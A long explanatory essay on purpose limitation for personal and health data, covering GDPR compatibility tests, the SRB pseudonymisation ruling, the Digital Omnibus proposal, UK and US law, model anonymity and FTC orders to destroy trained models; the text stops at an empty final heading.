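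Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,279 UK adults. About a third remembered stories about Palantir. Of these, 41% said the coverage had made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29% said it had not. For stories about UK Biobank, the figures were 29% and 32%. This suggests that Palantir mattered more than the UK Biobank breach, although people are often poor judges of what influences them.

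People are also poor judges of whether they have opted out. In the same survey, 27% thought they had, while the actual national rate was 5.62%. Those who said they had opted out were more confident than average in the NHS's protection of their data, but most of them had probably not opted out. Other surveys that ask people whether they avoid services, including surveys of immigrants, may be unreliable for the same reason.

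Opting out may also not have the effect a patient intends. The national opt-out covers research and planning, so it would not stop a hospital from using Palantir's software to schedule a patient's operation. Someone who opts out because of Palantir may mainly be withdrawing their records from university researchers.

### What happens to forecasts when people leave

People don't leave at random. In 2021, the opt-out rate ranged from 0.3% in Bradford City to over 10% in Oldham, and 1% of GP practices accounted for 16% of all opt-outs, according to use MY data's *National Data Opt-Out updated figures* (2021). If people did leave at random, forecasting models would be little affected, because losing 5% of records that way makes an estimated rate only about 3% less precise.

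The damage depends on how many people leave and how much they differ from those who stay:

error = share who leave × (rate among those who stay − rate among those who leave)

Suppose that 1,000 immigrants in a region have diabetes and 400 of them stop using any service that keeps records. Of the 600 who keep using these services, 10% have an emergency admission within a year. Of the 400 who stop, 25% do, because they no longer get insulin regularly. Their admissions are not linked to their earlier records because they go to hospitals outside the region or give false names. The true rate for the group is 16%, but a model trained on the remaining records would estimate 10%. The error is 0.4 × (10% − 25%), or minus 6 percentage points. Adding more records of people who kept using the services would narrow the uncertainty around the 10% estimate without correcting this error.

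Analysts can sometimes correct this by giving extra weight to people who resemble those who left. For example, if young men leave more often, the remaining young men can count for more. This works only if the people who left have the same risk as people with similar records who stayed. It would fail here because the people who left are at higher risk as a result of no longer getting care.

In *Over 100 digital data and tech staff*, nhsdataanalyststogether says that more than 100 NHS data staff have warned that losing patients' trust will make the data less complete. medConfidential replies in *GPDOO numbers* (2026) that if opt-outs had done material harm, researchers would have found it in the pandemic dataset and "shouted" about it. That is not a proper test, because it is hard to notice a gap using only the data that remain. But the formula suggests that medConfidential is roughly right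 about national averages. If 5% of patients opted out and had twice the 10% risk of everyone else, the error would be only half a percentage point. The error could be far larger for a small group in which many people opt out.

Avoiding care does more damage than opting out, because it also makes the scores of the people who stay away less accurate. The health authority's model gave Marta a score of 40% because she had missed two appointments and left a prescription uncollected. If she becomes afraid of the clinic and stops booking appointments, her record will show no new missed appointments or uncollected prescriptions. Using the next year's data, the model will place her among the patients with a 5% risk, so the nurse will not call her.

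## The legal test for using data for a new purpose

Under European law, a hospital can usually use its appointment records to predict which patients will miss their next visit. It normally can't give the same records to a bank that wants to predict which patients will fail to repay a loan. Both are secondary uses, and both forecasts might be accurate. The law treats them differently because reminding patients about appointments is closely related to the hospital's reason for keeping the records, while lending money is not.

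### Origins of the rule

In 1973 a committee advising the US health department published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. One of its five principles was that people must be able to prevent an organisation from using their information for a new purpose without their consent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a looser version in its privacy guidelines of 1980. Organisations had to state their purposes by the time they collected the data, but could later use it without consent in ways "not incompatible" with those purposes. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave the rule constitutional force on 15 December 1983. West Germany had planned a census whose answers officials could also use to correct local population registers. The court struck down that part of the law because people must be able to know what the state will do with answers it forces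 them to give. It added that no data is trivial once it can be processed automatically, because linking it to other data can make any detail revealing.

### How the European test works

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Article 5(1)(b) requires organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids them to process it further in a way incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) sets out how to judge compatibility.

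An organisation that wants to reuse data has to ask whether the new use has a different purpose. Funta and Kohlenz point out that new technology alone doesn't change the purpose. A hospital that moves its appointment book from paper to a computer still uses the data to book appointments. Their example of a real change is a shop that collects addresses to deliver goods and later uses them to train a system that recommends products, so that it can sell more.

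If the purpose has changed, the organisation can ask for consent or rely on a law that permits the new use for an important public aim, such as preventing crime. Otherwise it must weigh five factors:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, especially whether they concern health or criminal convictions
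- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation

The GDPR's list of factors is not exhaustive, and it assigns them no weights. The EU's Court of Justice gave some guidance in a 2022 case about Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider. After a technical fault, Digi copied customers' data into a test database and left the copy there for about a year and a half, until a hacker got in. The court said the factors are meant to ensure a "concrete, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the new one. Fixing faults that affected subscribers was closely enough linked to serving them, but keeping the copy after the repair broke a separate rule on how long organisations may store data.

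Even if the new purpose is compatible, the law requires the organisation to tell people about it before the new use starts, and using health data requires an additional justification, such as providing care. The compatibility test's main practical weakness is that the organisation carries it out itself. A regulator may never see the result unless someone complains.

### One hospital and two forecasts

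Suppose a hospital has five years of appointment records showing each patient's name, clinic, appointment dates and attendance. It trains a forecasting model on them, and a nurse telephones patients who are likely to miss their next visit. Later, a bank offers to buy the records because it has noticed that people who miss appointments also tend to miss loan payments. It wants to use attendance to score loan applicants.

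| Factor | Predicting missed appointments | Predicting credit default |
|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Close, because the hospital keeps the records to run its appointments | Almost none |
| Context | The hospital uses its own patients' records | Patients needed treatment and expected confidentiality |
| Nature of the data | Health data, since a visit to a diabetes clinic reveals the illness | The same health data |
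| Consequences | A telephone call | A refused loan or a higher interest rate |
| Safeguards | The hospital can limit access and use coded records for training | Codes help little, because the bank has to attach each score to a named applicant |

The sensitivity of the data counts against both forecasts, but everything else favours the hospital's. The hospital could lose that advantage if it used the scores to double-book appointments. Suppose the model flags 100 appointments and the patients miss 40 of them. If the hospital has booked a second patient into every flagged slot, up to 60 pairs of patients will arrive at the same time, and one of each pair will have to wait. If the flagged patients are mostly people who depend on unreliable buses, double-booking makes care worse for those who already struggle to get there. The hospital would still be managing appointments, but these consequences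 would make the new purpose harder to justify.

The bank's plan fails on nearly every factor, and it would fail even if the forecast were useful. Suppose 4% of all borrowers default, compared with 8% of those who have missed two hospital appointments. The bank could price its loans more precisely, but 920 out of every 1,000 people it rated as riskier would have repaid. The hospital would need its patients' freely given consent to sell the records, or a law that allowed the sale. Selling only its own missed-appointment scores wouldn't avoid this requirement, because a score attached to Marta's name is also personal data, and the bank would be using it for the same unrelated purpose.

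Lawyers also have to decide which stages of work on a model count as separate purposes. PANELFIT's *Purpose limitation*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, advises developers to treat training, validation and deployment as separate purposes, and to reassess the purpose if the system produces unexpected results. Funta and Kohlenz similarly argue that each stage may involve a change of purpose. Separating training from scoring makes sense because they can affect different people in different ways. It is less clear why validation needs its own purpose, since developers test a model on records kept out of training only to check whether the training worked. Funta and Kohlenz are more persuasive when they doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough to count as a purpose. It describes a method, so a patient who read it on a form could not tell whether their data would be used to send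 them a reminder or to refuse them a loan.

### Research, statistics and the training of models

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, further use of personal data for scientific or historical research, for statistics or for archiving in the public interest does not count as incompatible with the original purpose, provided the organisation follows Article 89. That article requires safeguards, especially data minimisation. Researchers should use data that no longer identify anyone if their work allows it, and otherwise pseudonymised data if that is enough.

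Training a forecasting model closely resembles producing statistics, such as the health authority's table of 10,000 patients, which contained only counts and percentages. In 2016 the legal scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova argued that the exception for statistics could cover much of the analysis then known as big data. On this view, an organisation can train a model on old records without weighing the five factors. If it later uses the model on Marta's record to decide how to treat her, that use has a different purpose and must pass the test. This approach is attractive because researchers can learn from everyone's records while the test applies mainly to decisions that can hurt someone.

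Recital 162, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, makes it harder to accept that training a forecasting model counts as a statistical purpose. It describes statistical purposes as ones where the result is aggregate data, and where neither the result nor the personal data is used to support decisions about a particular person. A bank that trains a model to score loan applicants plans to use the result for such decisions. A defender could reply that recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, and that the decisions would concern new applicants whose records were not in the training data. But when an organisation trains a model only to make its own decisions, it is artificial to call the training statistics.

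The exception fits a university better if it wants to learn why patients miss appointments and has no plans to score anyone. But the university might license its model to a company two years later. The exception would already have covered the training, and the company may pass the separate test for scoring. If applicants supply all the facts that the model needs, the company can claim that it collected their data in order to score them. Whether the university may license the model depends partly on whether regulators regard the model itself as personal data, which they decide case by case.

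The research exception also doesn't cancel other promises about how the data will be used. The GP records used to train Foresight were restricted to Covid-19 purposes, so the complaint against the project would have remained even if everyone had agreed that it was scientific research.

### When coded records count as personal data

Purpose limitation applies only to personal data. Under the GDPR, data are personal if a person can be identified from them by means "reasonably likely to be used". Anonymised data therefore fall outside the GDPR. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, are harder to classify because someone usually keeps the key that links the codes to the names. Lawyers long disagreed about whether such data are personal for everyone as long as anyone has the key, or whether it depends on who holds the data.

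The Court of Justice largely adopted the second view on 4 September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had arranged the sale of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to Banco Santander in 2017. It invited former shareholders and creditors to comment, replaced their names with codes and sent some comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, and the SRB challenged its decision in court.

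The judges held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. If the coding prevents a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. The SRB still lost on the main point. It had the key, so the comments were personal data for the SRB. It therefore had to tell people, when it collected their comments, who would receive them, even if Deloitte could not identify anyone.

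Suppose Marta's hospital sends coded appointment histories to a software company. The hospital must treat them as personal data, weigh the five factors before sharing them and tell patients about the company. If the company has no other information about the patients, the GDPR may not apply to its use of the histories. But the histories contain dates and places, and a few of these can be enough to single someone out, as de Montjoye and colleagues showed with phone records. If the company later buys phone location data, it could match many patients to their phones, and the unchanged file would become personal data. A regulator could not tell from the file alone whether it was personal data, and would have to find out what else the company holds.

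In an earlier case, the court also held that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort. Relying on a legal ban is reasonable when the data is held by a university that has signed a contract and could lose its funding, but it is much less reassuring when the holder is a thief or an immigration agency that can change its own policy.

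### The proposal to amend the GDPR

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus*, published on 19 November 2025, would amend several of these rules. It is still a proposal, so the existing GDPR applies.

The most contested change concerned the definition of personal data. The Commission wanted to specify in Article 4 that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. Germany had pressed for something similar. In the *German Proposal on Drafting Language* (2026), it called one paragraph of the *SRB* ruling crucial to "relative anonymity". White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, objected that the Commission's change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

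The difference would matter if the software company sold its coded appointment histories to a data broker that could match them to names. Under the Commission's wording, the company could argue that the histories were never personal data in its hands, so purpose limitation did not restrict the sale. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, takes the opposite approach. Its explanatory passages state that data can become personal for both the sender and the recipient when an organisation makes them available to someone who can identify the people in them. This rule is better for the people in the records, because the sale exposes them.

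The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). It kept the current definition of personal data and wants the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national regulators, to give guidance on pseudonymisation. Supporters of a bolder reform were already disappointed in June. Truth on the Market complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that much of what remained had moved into recitals and EDPB guidance, which are not binding in the way an article of the law is.

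The proposal would also strengthen the research exception. Current law treats research as "not incompatible" with the original purpose. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) compares this with the Commission's version, in which research would count as compatible "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)". The change is modest, because most lawyers already think the current wording makes the five factors in Article 6(4) unnecessary. The Council of the EU presented its own version as clarifying this, and the June draft expressly made the exception subject to appropriate safeguards.

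The definition of research matters more. The Commission's definition covers research that applies existing knowledge "in novel ways". The research may also further a commercial interest, provided it aims to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warns that companies could use this definition to bring large-scale AI development under rules meant for public-interest science. The Council's draft would require research to be autonomous and independent and to produce transparent, verifiable results. A bank that trained a secret credit model would have trouble meeting the Council's conditions, but it could try to meet the Commission's by publishing a short paper about its method.

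A separate article deals with AI. The campaign group noyb's *AI* (2026) seems to overstate its effect in claiming that the Council's text would make any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. The June draft let organisations rely on a "legitimate interest" in developing AI only where the interests of the people concerned did not outweigh it, and left the GDPR's other principles in place. Even an organisation with a legitimate interest in training a model would therefore still have to show that the new purpose was compatible. But noyb has a point about the likely effect in practice, because if the law names AI development as a legitimate interest, a patient who objects will probably find it harder to argue that their interests outweigh the hospital's.

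The proposal also makes an exception for sensitive data that end up in training data by accident. It would not help the hospital, because a model that forecasts illness needs health data, and the hospital would include them deliberately.

Parliament has to agree its own position before it can negotiate with the Council. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that Parliament's position was due in February 2027. It also reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia had voted against the Council's text, although noyb lists Germany among the text's supporters. The timetable may slip. In December 2026 the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

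### Britain's list of approved purposes

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moves the compatibility test into a new Article 8A, which keeps essentially the same five factors. The Act also lists purposes that organisations may treat as compatible without weighing those factors, including detecting or preventing crime, responding to emergencies, protecting vulnerable people and collecting tax. Ministers can add to the list with Parliament's approval. These rules took effect in February 2026.

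The list makes urgent decisions easier. A school that suspects a child is in danger should not have to debate the link between attendance records and child protection before it calls a social worker. But the same words could cover the routine transfer of records to a system that scores every pupil. Pasco County's sheriff also described a register of children as a way to prevent crime and protect the vulnerable. In Britain, such a transfer would no longer have to pass the compatibility test, though it would still have to be necessary and have a legal basis, and doctors would still owe their patients confidentiality.

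The Act also defines scientific research broadly, to include privately funded and commercial work. It makes Recital 162's condition on statistics legally binding, so an organisation cannot claim the statistics exception and then use the results for decisions about the people whose data it processed. This settles part of the argument about model training that is still open in the EU.

### The AI Act's bans

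The EU's AI Act forbids some uses, whatever an organisation promised when it collected the data. Two of its bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025, overlap substantially with purpose limitation.

One ban concerns social scoring. Companies and governments may not use AI to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban also covers treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The bank that scored applicants by five years of hospital attendance could well fall under it. A bank that uses applicants' repayment histories would not, because the data come from a related context and bear directly on the loan. The Commission's guidelines on the bans give the example of a life insurer that obtains irrelevant spending data from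 a bank and uses it to set premiums.

The other ban covers AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits and characteristics to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

The word "solely" leaves a large gap in the ban. A police force that combined school grades with one arrest could argue that its score no longer relied on profiling alone. The definition of AI leaves another gap, because the Act generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Pasco's fixed thresholds for labelling pupils might therefore have escaped the ban even if the Act had applied in Florida, though the pupils would have been no better off than if a trained model had selected them.

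Dutch judges struck down SyRI using the right to respect for private life, so courts can act against such a system without a specific ban. But someone had to sue first, and a clear ban gives officials a reason not to build one.

### Health records across the EU

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, specifies in the most detail which secondary uses are acceptable. Hospitals and other holders of health data will have to make that data available for approved projects. Most of these rules apply from 26 March 2029, and those for some kinds of data, including genetic data, apply from March 2031.

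Permitted purposes include public health, official statistics, teaching, scientific research and improving care. Research expressly includes training and testing algorithms, so this work can qualify without counting as statistics. A researcher must apply to a national health data access body, which decides whether the project has a permitted purpose and needs the requested data. The researcher then works in a secure research environment and may take out only results that are not personal data, so a model that has memorised patients' records should not be taken out.

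The regulation also forbids using the data to make decisions that harm people based on their health data, to offer them worse terms for a job, insurance or a loan, or to advertise to them. The bank would not need to weigh five factors, because these uses are banned outright. Users also may not try to identify the people in the data.

Patients can opt out of secondary use without giving a reason, though member states may make exceptions for certain important public purposes. This gives people less control than the 1973 committee wanted, since their data will be included unless they object. It is still a stronger right than patients had under the national opt-out in the case of Foresight.

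The list of forbidden uses is strongest when someone uses a patient's own data against that patient. Its effect is less clear when a company trains a model on other people's health data for a permitted purpose and a bank later applies the model to facts from a loan application. The bank never receives hospital records, and the applicant may never have been a patient. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier worry about the same kind of case, in which an employer uses a depression detector in job interviews.

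### "Routine use" in the United States

The US Privacy Act of 1974 followed the 1973 committee's report and also relies on compatibility. It covers federal agencies, and no general federal law applies purpose limitation to American companies. An agency may not disclose a person's record without their written consent unless an exception applies. The most flexible exception allows a "routine use", which the Act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must publish each routine use in the government's official journal, the *Federal Register*, and give the public 30 days to comment, but it does not need anyone's approval.

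Agencies soon stretched the exception. In 1977 the health department started Project Match, which compared welfare rolls with the government's payroll to find federal employees who were wrongly claiming welfare. The Civil Service Commission, which held personnel records, first objected that it had not collected them to detect welfare abuse. It later gave way, and the agencies treated the comparison as a routine use. The project had a legitimate aim, since people who cheat take money meant for the poor. But if catching any wrongdoing is compatible with employing someone, it is hard to think of a government search that would be incompatible. Congress responded in 1988 with a law that left the definition of routine use unchanged but required written agreements and oversight boards for such matching, and gave people a chance to dispute a match before losing their benefits.

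Some courts have read "compatible" more strictly. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), Navy investigators had sent a file about a Marine reservist to his civilian employer, the immigration service. An appeals court ruled that the disclosure needed a "concrete relationship or similarity" to the Navy's reason for gathering the information, and that the employer's interest in his integrity was not enough. Thirty-three years later, the EU court used a similar phrase in the Digi case. Another appeals court took a looser view in 1993, reasoning that in ordinary English two purposes are compatible if they can exist together without conflict. The bank could get the hospital's records under that standard, because treating diabetes and pricing loans do not conflict.

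Many agencies now publish a blanket routine use that lets them send law enforcement any record suggesting that someone has broken the law. The notices are public, but a patient or taxpayer would have to read the *Federal Register* to find them. The Act does not cover immigrants without permanent residence, as the Medicaid litigation showed.

### Whether a stated purpose can bind anyone

Critics attack purpose limitation from opposite directions. Some think it prevents too much. Biega and Finck quote Mayer-Schönberger and Padova, who wrote that big data must be "reused for different purposes over and over again" to reach its potential. They also quote the legal scholars Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins, who predicted in 2016 that the principle "will have to be abandoned". (Moerel hasn't welcomed every attempt to loosen the law, however. White reports that she thinks the Commission's original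 proposals on AI training create more problems than they solve.)

Other critics think the rule prevents too little, because an organisation can write its purpose so broadly that every later use fits. If the hospital told patients it would use their data "to improve services", it could defend almost anything, perhaps even a deal with a bank that paid for new equipment. In 2013 the EU's data protection regulators warned that phrases such as "improving users' experience" and "future research" are usually too vague, but organisations have continued to use similar ones. Even a purpose that sounds narrow can be interpreted broadly, as "Covid-19" was for Foresight.

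Biega and Finck reply that purpose limitation is still useful and that the causes of its failures can be fixed. They blame a lack of concrete guidance for developers, the difficulty of turning legal principles into something measurable, the cost of removing personal data from trained models, and weak enforcement. Their technical evidence mainly concerns how little data many systems need, so it supports data minimisation more directly than purpose limitation. But they are right that a rule can't be judged fairly when regulators rarely enforce it.

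A stated purpose can be binding if it clearly rules out some uses. "To predict which diabetes patients will miss a check-up, so that a nurse can call them" excludes use by banks, insurers and the police without any weighing of factors. The hospital can still openly ask for further uses later. But it has little reason to be this specific voluntarily, because a vaguer purpose allows more uses and has no downside unless a regulator objects. The European Health Data Space changes this by making researchers state their purpose to an outside body before they see any records. This will be slower, and the access bodies may approve too much or too little. But under the GDPR the hospital would judge its own request, and under the Privacy Act an agency can write the exception it needs and publish it where few patients will see it.

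## Limits on trained models and orders to delete them

In the health authority's table, 40% of the 500 patients who missed two appointments and left a prescription uncollected had an emergency admission. Nobody could identify Marta from that row, so the figure is anonymised data. If the authority sold the table to an insurer, the GDPR would not cover the transfer. It would apply again when the insurer looked up its own customers in the table. By then the insurer would have a working model, and people who need insurance can hardly refuse to be scored.

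Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the GDPR leaves a regulatory gap between training a model and using it. The GDPR covers training a model on personal data and applying it to a particular person. If the owner stores, copies or sells the model between those steps, the GDPR applies only if the model itself contains personal data.

### When a model counts as anonymous

Regulators disagreed on when a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) found this argument unconvincing in *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*. Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position that September, and the board adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) in response on 17 December.

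The board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so regulators have to judge each case. Some models are never anonymous, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice. In others, facts about people may remain "absorbed" in the weights. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. As with other data, regulators must consider the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

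The language model that repeated names and dates from Yale patients' notes would clearly fail this test. A model that behaves almost the same on patients in its training data as on other patients would be much more likely to pass, but its developer would still have to document the evidence, because the board does not accept a claim of anonymity without it. The board's secretariat warned in a presentation that "the bar is high" (EDPB, 2025).

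The opinion says the likelihood of identification must be "insignificant" but doesn't attach a number to that, so the threshold is unclear. In the HIV clinic example, an attack on the best-protected model raised the probability that a flagged person was a patient from 1% to 5%, and regulators could disagree about whether that is insignificant. In July 2025 the French regulator, CNIL, advised developers to test their models with re-identification attacks, which at least gives regulators figures to discuss.

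In an early decision that drew on a different part of the opinion, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused in May 2025 to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, because it accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in doing so. That November, courts in two copyright cases reached different conclusions on the related question of whether a model contains its training data. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, since simple prompts could make the models reproduce them, while the High Court in London found that an image model did not store copies of its training pictures.

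### If the training was unlawful

Suppose a company has no right to use recordings of psychiatric patients but trains a depression detector on them anyway. If the model still contains personal data and the company keeps using it, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wants regulators to decide case by case whether the later use is also unlawful. If the company relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis for that use, the unlawful training counts against it.

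If the company sells that model to an employer, the employer has to make its own checks. It should ask where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation, and check more thoroughly if the model poses greater risks to the patients. The AI Act requires sellers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the board says such a declaration isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

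If the company has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model, and the unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. The employer would still have to follow the GDPR when processing applicants' voices.

This last rule is logical, because data protection law protects the patients in the recordings, and the model no longer exposes them. But it does not protect job applicants, and it lets the company profit from recordings it should never have used. Regulators can prevent that by acting against the original training. They can fine the company, or order it to delete some of the data or, if that is not enough, the entire dataset or the model. Any order must be proportionate, and a regulator may accept retraining instead. The opinion expressly leaves out the compatibility test, so it does not explain when a developer may train a model on data collected for another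 purpose.

### Binding a model to its purpose

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to close the gap with what they call purpose limitation for models. Their first rule would limit the training, use and transfer of a model to the purposes for which its training data were collected. Their second would let a developer train a model on a dataset, even an anonymised one, only after establishing why the data were collected and showing that the model's purpose fits. The developer would have to state that purpose in advance, and it would bind every later owner of the model.

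They give UK Biobank as a warning, because it shared anonymised data with insurance companies. (UK Biobank has said that it allows access only for health research in the public interest.)

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's best argument for controlling the model itself, and not just its use, is that reuse is easy to hide. In their German article, they imagine a model that estimates people's risk of hepatitis B from their social media activity. A recruitment company builds it into a larger model that reports only whether to invite someone to an interview. The software never displays or stores the hepatitis estimate, so a rejected applicant could not prove that the estimate played any part in the decision.

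A body under democratic control, rather than the people in the training data, would decide what a model may be used for. In the interview with heise online, Ruschemeier argues that no individual can make such a decision for the entire community. Developers would have to assess how others might misuse a model, and register it in a public database if it could serve a high-risk purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier have since explored using the AI Act's database for this. The Act already requires developers of high-risk systems to document why their training data were originally collected, but it doesn't require the new purpose to match the original one.

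The two researchers describe the required match inconsistently. The first rule seems to require the same purpose, but elsewhere they ask only for a compatible one. Marta's clinic recorded her missed check-up to offer her another appointment, so a strict reading would forbid the authority's model even if a nurse used it to call patients at risk. The looser reading would allow the nurse's calls and still exclude the insurer. That is a better result, but it would bring back the vague compatibility test they criticise in the GDPR.

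### Chatbots, open release and research

The proposal works best for models with a narrow use, such as a depression detector. The developer of a general-purpose language model cannot list every use in advance, because the same model can translate a letter, write software or guess a stranger's income from their posts. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that promotes data-driven innovation, asked the UK's regulator to refine how it applies even the existing rule to generative AI.

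Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would allow models that pose a systemic risk only for listed purposes, users and settings, and they accept that this excludes open-ended ones. Taken literally, this would ban the most powerful general assistants in their current form. Many people would lose a useful tool because others might misuse it, so a list of forbidden uses seems more proportionate for these models.

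Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot take it back. The researchers would therefore require developers to get the authority's permission before openly releasing a model with high-risk uses. The authority could instead require hosted access, where users send queries to a model on the developer's computers. The developer could then refuse access to an insurer while still letting outside researchers test the model. Hosted access also protects the training data, because outsiders never get the weights.

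In their January 2024 preprint, the researchers feared that the AI Act would exempt many open models entirely. The final Act is stricter than they feared and covers an openly released system if someone uses it for a high-risk purpose, such as setting health insurance prices.

Enforcement may be the proposal's weakest point. Ruschemeier told heise online that models are easier to regulate than datasets because they need a certain infrastructure and cannot suddenly appear all over the world. That is true of the largest models, but the health authority's table is tiny and needs no such infrastructure. A company could also query a medical model thousands of times and train its own model on the answers. The researchers would reply that whoever uses a model must prove where it came from, so a model without a documented origin would be unlawful. This burden of proof is sensible, but someone would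 still have to inspect the insurer's computers. The developer would also make the first assessment of possible misuse, and has an obvious reason to find none.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier have a better answer to the charge that their rules would obstruct research. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt has argued that fixing a purpose in advance makes little sense if the value of data lies in unexpected patterns. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would accept basic research as a purpose, so scientists could explore freely, and would require a new review only before someone put the resulting model to practical use. If a depression detector turned out to recognise early Parkinson's disease, patients would have to wait for that review, though a responsible hospital would want to test the model first anyway.

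Combining datasets would be harder. The national version of Foresight used eight. If one of them may be used only for Covid research, the same limit applies to the whole model, because nobody can separate what it learned from each dataset. Researchers who combined a dataset restricted to Covid research with one collected only to improve diabetes care might have no permitted use for the resulting model.

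### Licences that forbid certain uses

Developers can already restrict a model's use by contract. In 2022 the international research project BigScience released its language model BLOOM under a Responsible AI License. Anyone could download BLOOM, but the licence forbids using it to predict that someone will commit a crime or fraud, or to make fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. Anyone who passes on a modified version has to include the same restrictions.

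A licence can take effect without a new law and apply to users in several countries. But usually only the licensor can enforce it, and a research project may not have the money or desire to sue an insurer. A rejected job applicant usually can't enforce the licence because they are not a party to the contract. The licensor also writes the terms, so a company that wants to sell to insurers can leave insurance off the list of prohibited uses. Purpose limitation for models would take these choices away from the developer.

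Licences work better if the data holder controls access. PhysioNet, which distributes the MIMIC-IV hospital records, tells researchers to treat any model trained on the records as sensitive and to share it only through PhysioNet, under the agreement that covers them. Researchers who break the rules risk losing access to data they need for their work.

Mühlhoff wants similar limits for open data, which anyone can normally reuse for any purpose. The researchers Dulong de Rosnay and Benhamou have drafted Open Data Commons licences for this kind of sharing. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* reports that they hoped public feedback would help fix the drafts, and that a discussion of the drafts raised the problem of making such licences compatible with people's consent and with existing licences for models. For example, a licence cannot consent for a patient who never agreed.

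### Orders to destroy models

American regulators have gone further and ordered companies to destroy models. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that if a company deletes wrongly collected data but keeps an algorithm developed from it, the company still has what it wanted from the data.

The FTC first used this remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. According to Mintz (2024), the company had to delete "any algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from that data. The order set a precedent but had little practical effect, since Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt the year before.

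The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*. The January 2021 settlement gave the company 90 days to destroy every model it had developed with the wrongly used photos. By then, it had closed the app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said that its latest face recognition model did not use the photos. The order kept the old models off the market, but the company could stay in the face recognition business.

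In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy models built on data from Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the company had collected the children's data without proper parental consent. The agency could also demand a $1.5 million penalty because the children's privacy law allows fines. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete the photos from a face recognition system that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and any algorithms developed from those photos. It also had to tell other companies to delete any they held.

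The strongest argument for such orders is deterrence. The FTC often cannot fine a company for a first offence, so losing an expensive model may be the only serious penalty. There is little public evidence about how well the orders work. The FTC relies largely on companies' sworn statements, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether an old model contributed to a new product.

The FTC now seems less willing to order deletion. In late March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given about three million user photos to the face recognition company Clarifai in 2014, in breach of its own privacy policy. OkCupid paid no penalty, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing (The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*). On the day the settlement came out, Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms "the more extreme measures", though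 he did not rule it out (Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*).

Clarifai deleted the photos and any models trained on them anyway. It certified the deletion of the photos to the FTC on 7 April and told the office of Representative Lori Trahan about the models nine days later, according to The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should never have settled for less, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). By then Clarifai had held the photos for nearly twelve years, and face recognition models from 2014 were probably worth little.

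### Removing one person from a model

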